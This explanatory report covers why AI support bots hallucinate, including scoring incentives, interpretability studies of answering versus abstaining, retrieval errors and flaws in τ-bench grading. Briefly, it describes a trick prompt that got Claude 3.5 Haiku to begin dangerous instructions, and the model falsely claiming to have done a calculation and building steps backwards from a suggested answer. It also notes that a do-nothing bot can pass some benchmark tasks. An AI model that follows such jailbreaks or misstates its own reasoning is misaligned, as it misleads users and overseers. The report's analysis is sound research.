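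Two OpenAI models show the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, answering 20.6% correctly compared with 16.0%. But it also gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of the others.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. If its earlier answers stayed roughly the same, only about 9% of the added answers were right, compared with 43% of the earlier ones, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. Accuracy scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

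A penalty for errors changes the best policy. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer $-L$. The average score for answering is

$$q - L(1-q),$$

which is above zero exactly when

$$q > t, \qquad t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The value $t$ is the correctness threshold. A model that is 60% likely to be right should answer when an error costs 1 point and abstain when it costs 3:

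| Cost of an error, $L$ | Threshold, $t$ | Average score for answering at $q = 60\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Giving $t$ points for abstaining and none for an error has the same effect. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their main experiment because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

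Penalising wrong answers is not a new idea. Engineers working on pattern recognition analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections, where a system declines to classify an input, decades ago, and some school exams deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when they do, much like students who know the marking scheme.

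Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies out of ten. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply that invents a policy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding a few separate tests for hallucination will not be enough while the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses.

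### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score would discourage a developer from adopting a fix that works. They ran four leading models, accessed in February 2026, on the same SimpleQA questions. The fix was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood. Otherwise, the model abstained.

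The table gives percentages of all questions, for prompts that did not mention scoring. The percentage of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores as the accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct | Correct with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
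| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. With GPT-5, it removed about 30 points of wrong answers and 7 points of right ones. A help desk would probably accept that loss, but a developer who wanted to lead an accuracy table would not, because accuracy fell for all four models.

Stating the penalty in the question changed the models' behaviour even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's net score (the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones) rose from 2 to 22 points per hundred questions, and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. Adding the check improved every model's score further. At a penalty of zero, the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers, and every model's score improved there too. That result doesn't show that abstaining raises a score based on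 plain accuracy. It can't, because without a penalty a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the stakes were stated in the questions. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have earned a higher score, zero. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. A model that answered only when it was at least 75% likely to be right would on average score zero or better at a penalty of 3, so the negative scores mean that the models were overconfident. This is discouraging for a company that hopes to solve the problem by adding a line about the consequences of mistakes to the bot's instructions.

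The experiment has practical limits. Checking each answer requires running the model three times, and the check misses any error the model makes twice. The models were also tested without supplied documents, which most support bots have.

### How much current models guess

The models in that experiment are now old. The best published comparison of current models is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Its 3,000 questions cover business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. According to the firm's methodology, models answer without tools, so the answers have to come from their weights.

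The firm publishes a "hallucination rate" that readers often take for the share of answers that are wrong. Its actual definition is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. A model that answered all 3,000 questions and got 2,970 right would have a rate of 100% if it guessed wrong on the other 30, while a model that answered nothing would have a rate of 0%.

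In late October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. All the Claude and GPT figures are for maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning.

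GPT-6.2 Astra answered most questions correctly despite the 59%. Its accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's 79% and higher than Claude Opus 5.5's, which was about 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra's wrong answers must therefore have made up between 12% and 21% of all questions.

The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Each model's shares of correct and wrong answers can be roughly worked out from this score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate. The last two columns below apply higher penalties to the same answers. They are estimates from rounded figures, and nobody told the models about these penalties.

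| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score, $L=1$ | Score at $L=3$ | Score at $L=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads clearly when an error costs as much as a correct answer earns. At a penalty of 3 it is level with the two Gemini models, and at 9 it does worse than a model that never answers. Gemini 4 Argon, which gives the fewest correct answers of the four, comes out on top. The ranking depends on what an error costs, so a company can't choose a model for its help desk from accuracy alone. (The hallucination rate alone is no better. A model called LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest, at 8%.)

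These rates have also changed a lot in a year. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the benchmark's first version. When that version came out, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The newer version of the test has different questions, but the firm found that scores changed little between versions, so most of the drop must come from the models.

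This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that a model's tendency to guess is not fixed by how much it has learned, and that developers can reduce it greatly. It is weaker evidence for their explanation of why developers hadn't done so earlier, because nobody outside the companies knows what changed in training.

Benchmark scoring has begun to change too. In its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, answering one more question raises the combined score on these two measures only if the answer is more than about 58% likely to be right. This part of the index therefore no longer rewards blind guessing, but most of the index still consists of tasks on which a model earns nothing for abstaining.

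### Limits of the argument

The bound on pretrained models follows an earlier result. In 2023, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, showed that a calibrated model must hallucinate on arbitrary facts at about the singleton rate. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledged in 2025, that work left out prompts, answers such as "I don't know", and everything that happens after pretraining, so it doesn't prove that the problem can't be fixed, though its title may suggest that. Including these factors makes the theorem more realistic and makes it easier to see how models could avoid hallucinating.

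A model that always abstains never errs, and the theorem accounts for this through $\delta$. If the model always replies "I don't know" when asked for the missing birthday, that reply has a probability of 1, whereas the source of the training text always gives the date. All of the model's output falls in $T$ and none of the source's does, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. Such a model is useless for predicting text, so pretraining doesn't produce it. Post-training has no such constraint. Kalai and colleagues state that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should abstain where its training text would have given an answer.

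The bound therefore explains why base models make things up, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for the assistants that companies use. Gemini 4 Argon gives wrong answers to about 2% of some very hard questions, with the tradeoff that about half of them don't get a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues note that even for base models, the singleton rate can be a poor guide. Models have often invented references, although books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, on publishers' pages and in other works' references. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a worse store of titles than a database. This is plausible, but it means that a model can get a rule wrong even if the rule appears often in the training text.

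Kalavasis and colleagues, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan, study a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of this work, any model that generalises beyond its training data must fail at one or the other for broad classes of languages. A support bot needs only a narrow range of answers, so it loses less by giving up breadth than a general assistant would.

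The claim about scoring has less support than the theorem. Guessing certainly raises a model's expected score when only accuracy counts, and the SimpleQA experiment shows that a useful check lowers accuracy. Neither shows that developers have rejected such checks for that reason, or that a model trained under a different score would guess less. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, one tuned for accuracy and the other for a score that penalizes wrong answers. Developers may also avoid abstentions because users dislike them, in which case new scoreboards would change less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

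They acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure an answer must be, so a test that spells out the penalty is less like ordinary use than one that doesn't. A customer asking about a refund will not add that a wrong answer loses nine points. The operator would have to choose the threshold, and the model would have to estimate its own chance of being right, for which its internal activations carry some useful information. Grading replies only as right, wrong or abstaining also leaves no place for one such as "I think it's 30 days, but please check", which may often be the best a bot can give.

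Training a model on the company's own rules may eventually make it hallucinate more. Gekhman and colleagues, in work that Kalai and colleagues cite, found that further training on new information can lower hallucination rates at first and then raise them.

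## How a model comes to answer when it does not know

Training makes a model likely to guess, but the same model may decline one question and invent an answer to the next. Whether it declines or invents an answer is mostly determined before it produces any text.

A model passes the question through a fixed series of layers to compute the probabilities for the first token of its reply. At each layer, small units take in a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and add to its values. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The customer will probably get an apology if "Unfortunately" has the highest score, and an answer if "Yes" does.

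Researchers can read a model's hidden state, and they can also change it to see whether the reply changes. Changing it gives stronger evidence, because a pattern that accompanies refusals doesn't necessarily cause them.

### Familiar names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments of both kinds on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, old model. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns inside the model that respond to something recognisable, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name.

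Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about that name. Features related to sport raised the scores of words like "tennis", but features the researchers call "can't answer" features raised the score of an apology, which scored highest. These "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever the input is formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Without that format, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

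For Michael Jordan, the name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

The researchers then turned up the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model stopped apologising and said that Batkin plays chess. The change gave the model no information about Batkin and only removed its tendency to decline. When they turned the same features down during the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical", although it could name the sport without the intervention.

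This mechanism responds to whether the subject is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model can recall the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, but invented one when the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features.

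Anthropic says this error can occur when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy case is slightly different and probably more relevant to a help desk. The model connected him with the right field, which made its false answer more believable.

Similar features exist in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando found them in the base model and showed that they also control refusals in the chat version. Post-training may therefore have linked refusal to a familiarity signal that pretraining had already produced.

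The evidence on Claude comes from a few short prompts, and not every intervention worked. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the clearest effects appeared only when researchers changed features by much more than their normal activity. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and a support bot's input, with its instructions and documents, can be thousands of words long.

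### The preference before the first word

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining on a larger scale, with ten models of 3 to 14 billion weights. They used three sets of questions, each including some that could not be answered. In one set, these were about things like unsolved problems and future events. In the other two, they came with passages that lacked the necessary information.

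The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated every other token as the beginning of an answer. For a question $x$, let $z_{c^*}$ be the highest score of any answering token and $z_{a^*}$ the highest score of any refusing token. The commit-abstain margin is

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x).$$

If the margin is positive, the model's most likely first token begins an answer. The sign of the margin correctly indicated whether the full reply was an answer or a refusal in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions began as an answer and then turned into a refusal.

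The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. But it still favored answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and declining about 29% of the answerable ones. The models were therefore poor at telling the two kinds apart, rather than simply biased toward answering. Requiring a higher margin before answering would prevent some false answers but cause more needless refusals.

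Since each unit adds its output to the hidden state, the margin can be written as a sum:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x),$$

where $v_k$ is the contribution of unit $k$ and $\kappa$ collects the terms that belong to no unit. A positive $v_k$ pushes towards answering and a negative one towards declining.

In one example, Llama 3B had to say whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. It said yes, with a margin of 7.94. A single unit in layer 19 contributed 8.27, and everything else added up to −0.33, a slight preference for declining. (The benchmark labels this question unanswerable because it describes an open research problem, but "yes" seems a fairly reasonable reply.)

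To find the units that affect the margin, the researchers gave each candidate unit a gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close them all. Units whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close count as commitment-promoting, and units whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open count as abstention-promoting. Together they form the commit-abstain circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's units.

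In all ten models, more units promoted answering than declining in the first 60% of the layers. The push towards answering grew until about 80% of the way through the layers, even when the model went on to decline, in which case it then fell sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because a late correction is too weak to undo an early commitment to answering.

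The evidence for this timing is better than the evidence for two opposing groups of units. When the abstention-promoting units were removed, models switched from declining to answering on 17.1% of the test questions and from answering to declining on 7.8%, as the account predicts. But nearly all of the difference came from Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini. In the other eight models, about 9% of questions switched in each direction.

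When the commitment-promoting units were removed, 31.7% of questions switched to answering and only 3.4% to declining, although the removal should have made the models decline more. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these units help the model separate answerable from unanswerable questions. This is plausible, but it makes "commitment-promoting" a misleading name. "Abstention-promoting" is similarly misleading, because a unit can count as abstention-promoting even if it always pushes towards answering, as long as it pushes harder on unanswerable questions.

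Strengthening the abstention-promoting units gave results that fit the account better. Tripling their output reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%, which would frustrate many customers.

A small classifier avoided this trade-off by using the units' separate contributions instead of their sum. It sorted 81.4% of questions correctly, compared with 69.2% for the margin, and declined only 12.7% of the answerable ones. The separate contributions therefore contain information that is lost in their sum.

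Some of that information may come from the wording of the question. The classifier's gain was about 22 percentage points on the set with unsolved problems and future events, which are often recognisable from the wording alone, compared with 7 or 8 points on the two sets with passages. Nguyen and colleagues compared the classifier with one trained on other units, but not with one given only the question.

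They also left out wrong answers to answerable questions. Most help desk questions are answerable, because a shop's refund limit exists whether or not the model has learned it.

### Steering a model towards refusal

Kazei covers both gaps with ConfabQA, a benchmark of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. It has 143 questions on well-known facts, 153 on obscure facts that the training text probably contained, and 488 on more recent events. Qwen3-1.7B answered 30.0% correctly, refused 18.8% and got the rest wrong.

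The model refused to answer only questions about recent events. It answered all 153 obscure questions and got 102 wrong. It named Theodore Roosevelt as the 27th US president instead of William Howard Taft. It seems to refuse when a question mentions a recent year rather than when it lacks the answer. Some refusals also contained false statements, such as "As of February 2025, there is no United States Attorney General".

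This model appears to answer by default, the opposite of what Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, refused 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training sets the default. If so, a finding about one developer's model may not hold for another's.

To find out what the hidden state contains, Kazei trained a probe, a small classifier, on the state just before the first token. The probe had to predict whether a reply would be a refusal or a wrong answer. The useful comparison is with classifiers that saw only the question and its labels in the benchmark, such as its topic:

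| Prediction for Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | Best classifier without the hidden state | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 89.4% | 82.0% | +7.4 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 82.4% | 80.0% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions only | 80.5% | 83.0% | −2.5 |

The hidden state helps predict whether the model will refuse, but adds little or nothing to predicting whether an answer will be correct. A researcher who saw only the 82.4% might conclude that the model can internally tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For refusals, the difference was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise.

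Llama did much better at predicting correctness on two other sets of questions, where the probe beat the comparison by 25 and 21 points. Its developers had trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, which Kazei considers the most likely reason. A larger Qwen model showed no comparable improvement, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

The steering experiment pushed Qwen's hidden state once, just before the first token, along the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. The weak push was about a third the size of the hidden state, and the strong push was about the same size as the state. Each row of the table covers 30 questions.

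| Original reply | After a weak push towards answering | After a strong push towards refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40% still refusals, 53% wrong | 100% still refusals |
| Wrong answer | No refusals | 30% refusals |
| Correct answer | 100% still correct | 57% still correct |

The weak push turned 18 refusals into answers, and 16 of those answers were wrong, so the model had mostly been refusing questions it couldn't answer. The push left correct answers intact, which suggests that the direction affects whether the model refuses but not which facts it can produce. About half of the correct answers survived the opposite push. Random pushes of the same size as the weak one left nearly all refusals in place, so the effect depends on the direction of the push and not only on its size.

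Even with the strong push, only 30% of the wrong replies ended as refusals, though 97% began with typical refusal words, mostly "As". In one case, the model had originally named Luis Llosa as the director of the film *Emilia Pérez*, which Jacques Audiard directed. After the push, its reply began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez instead.

Kazei also searched 32,768 features for one that marks confabulation. Several marked refusals, but none marked wrong answers in general. In this model, a confabulation looks like an ordinary attempt to answer, except that the fact is missing. The features captured only about half the variation in the hidden states, so a marker may exist in the rest.

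These results come from a very small model, and the benchmark has errors. An automated check of 400 questions about recent events flagged 22 as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise.

### After the first words

The first token usually predicts whether a reply will be an answer or a refusal, but forcing that token often does not change the outcome. When Kazei made Qwen start with "As" without changing the hidden state, only 37% of the previously wrong replies became refusals. The opening normally reflects a hidden state that also shapes the rest of the reply, so forcing the opening alone changes little else. If a company makes its bot begin with a cautious phrase, the bot may therefore still invent the same answers and only sound more cautious.

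Anthropic found that once the model has started an answer, features for grammar and consistency push it to finish the sentence. In one test, a trick prompt led Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin dangerous instructions it would normally refuse to give. It changed course only at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However". Telling the model to leave out punctuation made the trick somewhat more effective. A model that begins to state a false policy may similarly finish the sentence before it has a good opportunity to correct it.

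The model also adds details that nobody asked for. Kazei tried 26 sports questions, none of which Qwen answered correctly, and left them out of the final benchmark. When asked who won baseball's 2023 World Series, Qwen replied that the "Los Angeles Dodgers defeated Chicago Cubs in seven games". The Texas Rangers won. The losing team and the number of games make the answer sound researched, but the Dodgers and the Cubs play in the same league and cannot meet in a World Series. For 2009, Qwen named the real winners, the New York Yankees, as the losers.

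When a model lacks a fact, the teams, dates or rules it invents probably come from common associations. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) followed a model's hidden state as it processed the word "bank" in a context about a river. Over successive layers, the state moved from words related to rivers towards words related to finance, and the model gave the financial answer. The study used tiny models, and its prompts contained the necessary clue, so the error was not caused by a missing fact. The same tendency to follow familiar associations would still explain why invented details are of the right general kind.

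A model can also give reasons for an answer that it has not worked out. Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of a large number, which it cannot easily calculate. The model wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the question included a suggested answer, the model worked backwards from it to produce intermediate steps that led there.

The "core security feature" in Sam's email may have been a reason of this kind.

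### A familiar product and a missing policy

These findings suggest that a help-desk bot is at particular risk of confabulating when its model has information about a product but not about the policy in question. Cursor was a well-known product in 2025, so the model behind Sam may well have had plenty of information about it. The model would have had none about a very recent change to login sessions unless Anysphere supplied it.

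If that model worked like Claude 3.5 Haiku, the product's name could have suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, as Karpathy's name did. The model would then have started to answer and continued with a rule common among software subscriptions. This is an inference, because Sam's underlying model is unknown and none of the experiments involved a company's policies.

An engineer could test whether a familiar product name suppresses refusal by asking a bot the same login question about a real product and an invented one, without supplying any documents. If it does, the bot should decline more often for the invented product. The name might make little difference with a model like Qwen3-1.7B, which answers by default.

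The result could also depend on the bot's standing instructions, which usually name the company and describe what it sells. This description might lead the model to treat even an obscure product as familiar, though it gives no information about the product's refund rules.

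## How answers go wrong when the company's documents are supplied

A model that never saw a shop's refund limit in training can still state it correctly if the operator puts the returns page into its input. Kalai and colleagues' bound on errors applies to facts that nothing in the text helps the model predict, so it no longer covers the refund limit once the page is supplied. The model only has to copy the limit from the page, and models learn to copy well.

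*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of supplying documents, using an invented bank with 698 documents about its products and procedures. Averaged over the models tested, bots completed about 2% of customers' requests without documents, 17–19% when they could search the documents, and 32% when they were given exactly the documents each request required. The requests were difficult, but the bots still failed at about two-thirds of them with the right documents in the input, so better search alone would not have been enough.

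### One refund question

The invented kettle shop refunds unopened goods within 60 days, but until last spring the limit was 30. Suppose a customer bought a kettle with a gift card 40 days ago, has not opened it, and asks whether they can return it and how they will be refunded. The correct answer is that they can return it and the shop will put the refund on a new gift card.

| What goes wrong | The bot's reply | Kind of error |
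|---|---|---|
| Staff know the gift card rule, but nobody has written it down | "Gift card purchases are non-refundable." | Confabulation |
| The search system still holds last year's returns page | "Our limit is 30 days, so it's too late." | Faithful report of an outdated page |
| The returns page gives 60 days, but a forgotten page on kitchen goods gives 30 | "Kitchen goods have a 30-day limit." | Faithful report of one page, with the conflict left out |
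| Search finds the rules for outside sellers who use the shop's website | "You had 14 days to return it." | Depends on the passage |
| Search finds the returns page but not the gift card page | "Yes, you have 60 days." | True but incomplete |
| The model fills that gap | "Yes, and we'll refund your bank account." | Confabulation |
| The model adds a link to a page that doesn't mention bank accounts | "We'll refund your bank account (see Returns)." | Confabulation with a false citation |

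A better model would not help with the outdated page. Stricter instructions to follow the documents would make matters slightly worse, because the bot would repeat the 30-day limit more reliably.

When two pages give different time limits, the bot should mention both or, if the pages are dated, use the limit from the newer one. If it averages them and says 45 days, the error is a confabulation because no page supports that answer.

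The 14-day reply is the hardest to classify. Search systems often work on passages cut from longer pages, as GOV.UK Chat's does, and a cut can separate a rule from the heading that shows whom it applies to. If the heading is missing, the model reported the passage faithfully, and the software that cut up the page caused the error. If the passage clearly concerns outside sellers and the model applies it to the shop's own kettle, the reply is a confabulation, because nothing in the input supports the claim, even though the 14-day figure comes from the passage.

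The false citation is probably the worst of the seven for the customer, because the link leads to a real page on the right subject. Software that only checks whether the link works will pass it. To catch the error, a person or program has to compare the page with the sentence that cites it, and these checks have problems too.

A search can't find a rule that isn't written down, but the search tool will usually still return something. In most of Shi and colleagues' set-ups, the tool returned the ten closest documents for every query, however poor the match. A model that searches for an unwritten rule on gift card refunds will therefore get pages about gift cards and pages about refunds, and has to recognise that none of them contains the rule.

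### When the documents lack the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied whether models notice when the supplied text lacks the information needed to answer a question. They call the text, or context, sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Text can be sufficient even if the answer requires combining several statements, as when a customer's order record names an outside seller and another page gives that seller's limit.

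The definition doesn't require the text to be true. Last year's returns page counts as sufficient context even though the answer it gives is wrong, while the two conflicting pages are insufficient even though one of them is right. The definition can therefore be used in a live system, where nobody has the correct answer to compare with. Given only the questions and the supplied text, a checking model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. A help desk could use such a checker to find questions that its documents don't cover, but not to find pages that are out of date.

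The researchers then gave several models general-knowledge questions, with and without documents. All the models declined less often once they had documents:

| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Part of this drop is welcome, because documents let a model answer questions that it would otherwise have to decline. But when the documents were insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined, especially when an answer required several steps. Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may raise a model's confidence. This would resemble what happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name made the model answer even though it lacked the relevant fact, but nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same.

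The models also gave some wrong answers when the context was sufficient. In some cases the document contradicted the benchmark's answer. In others the model combined the facts badly or got the arithmetic wrong. A bot with a correct returns page could make the same kind of mistake by miscounting the days since the purchase.

Blocking every answer for which the documents are insufficient would also block many correct answers, because the models were right on 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of those correct answers came from what the models had learned in training, and others were lucky guesses. A guesser has an even chance on a yes-or-no question such as "Can I return this?", so a bot with no relevant page could be right about half of the time, which would make its guessing hard to spot in a small test.

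Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and withheld answers that scored badly on the two together. This raised the share of correct answers among those that remained by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. Training models on examples that contained "I don't know" worked less well, because the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

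All of these models date from 2024, and developers have since made some models much more likely to decline, but reliability is still uneven. CAR-bench, set up for a 2026 competition between AI assistants, scores hallucination tasks separately from ordinary ones and counts a task only if the assistant succeeds in all three tries. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 80% of ordinary tasks but only 48% of hallucination tasks, while GPT-5 succeeded on 66% and 60%. A company that chose between them on ordinary tasks alone would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which does worse on hallucination tasks.

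### Succeeding every time

Support bots increasingly carry out requests as well as answer questions, so researchers also test whether they can complete a request. The best-known test is τ-bench (tau-bench), from 2024. A language model plays the customer, and the bot has to look up the records, apply the company's policy and make the right changes. *CAST* (2026) describes the retail part as having 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, including returns, exchanges and cancellations. The bot has 15 tools, seven of which can change the records.

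The benchmark's measure of reliability is pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that a bot completes the same task in all of $k$ independent tries. If it succeeds in $c$ out of $n$ trial runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure.

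If a bot handles the kettle return correctly in three out of four runs, its pass^1 is 75%. Four runs form six possible pairs, three of which contain no failure, so its pass^2 is 50%. Its pass^3 is 25%, and its pass^4 is zero. The later figures matter to a shop because many customers will make the same request, and the bot has to get it right for each of them.

The measure also distinguishes between bots with the same average success rate. A bot with a 61% chance of success on every try at every task would complete a given task eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, while a bot that always completed the same 61% of tasks and always failed the rest would have a pass^8 of 61%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives GPT-4o's original retail result as 61% on one try and 25% on all eight. GPT-4o was therefore reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

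That result is now out of date. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, ran recent models on the English benchmark while building a Japanese version. The figures below are average success rates over three runs, not pass^3, with a correction to the scoring.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
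| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% |

The correction matters most for the weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B. The original software treated an empty reply as a technical fault, retried, and left the run out of the score if the fault persisted, even though a customer who gets no reply has not been helped. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its airline conversations with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%, higher than any of the larger models.

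Some of the tasks are faulty too. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a university leaderboard for AI agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Developers have since revised the benchmark, but Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid. In one type of invalid task, the simulated customer has several payment cards and no instructions on which to use, so the bot passes only if it happens to pick the card in the answer key.

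GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 95.1% of the time on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair. On the six that needed repair, it succeeded 27.8% of the time in the original version and 77.8% in the repaired Japanese version. Translation can't explain the gain, because the model did worse in Japanese on the tasks that weren't repaired. Much of the remaining failure on the airline test therefore seems to come from faults in the test. The retail test is different, because the model succeeded on only 82.5% of the tasks there that needed no repair.

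### What the score leaves out

A bot can score high on τ-bench and still give customers false information. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists incorrect information among the failures that such tasks bring out, along with broken policies, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests. The benchmark's grade covers these failures unevenly because it depends on whether the company's records end up in the right state and, for some tasks, on whether the reply contains certain required text.

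In one airline task, the customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. The bot should refuse and leave the records unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a bot that does nothing passes this task. It would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones, however many times they were run. A bot that refused the refund by citing an invented policy would presumably pass too, although its reply would contain the same kind of error as Sam's email.

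The banking test that Shi and colleagues built on top of τ-bench has a similar gap. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) gives the grade for one run, $\tau$, as

$$r(\tau) = \mathbf{1}\{S_{\text{DB}}^{\text{final}} = S_{\text{DB}}^{\text{gold}}\} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{A^{\text{required}} \subseteq A(\tau)\}.$$

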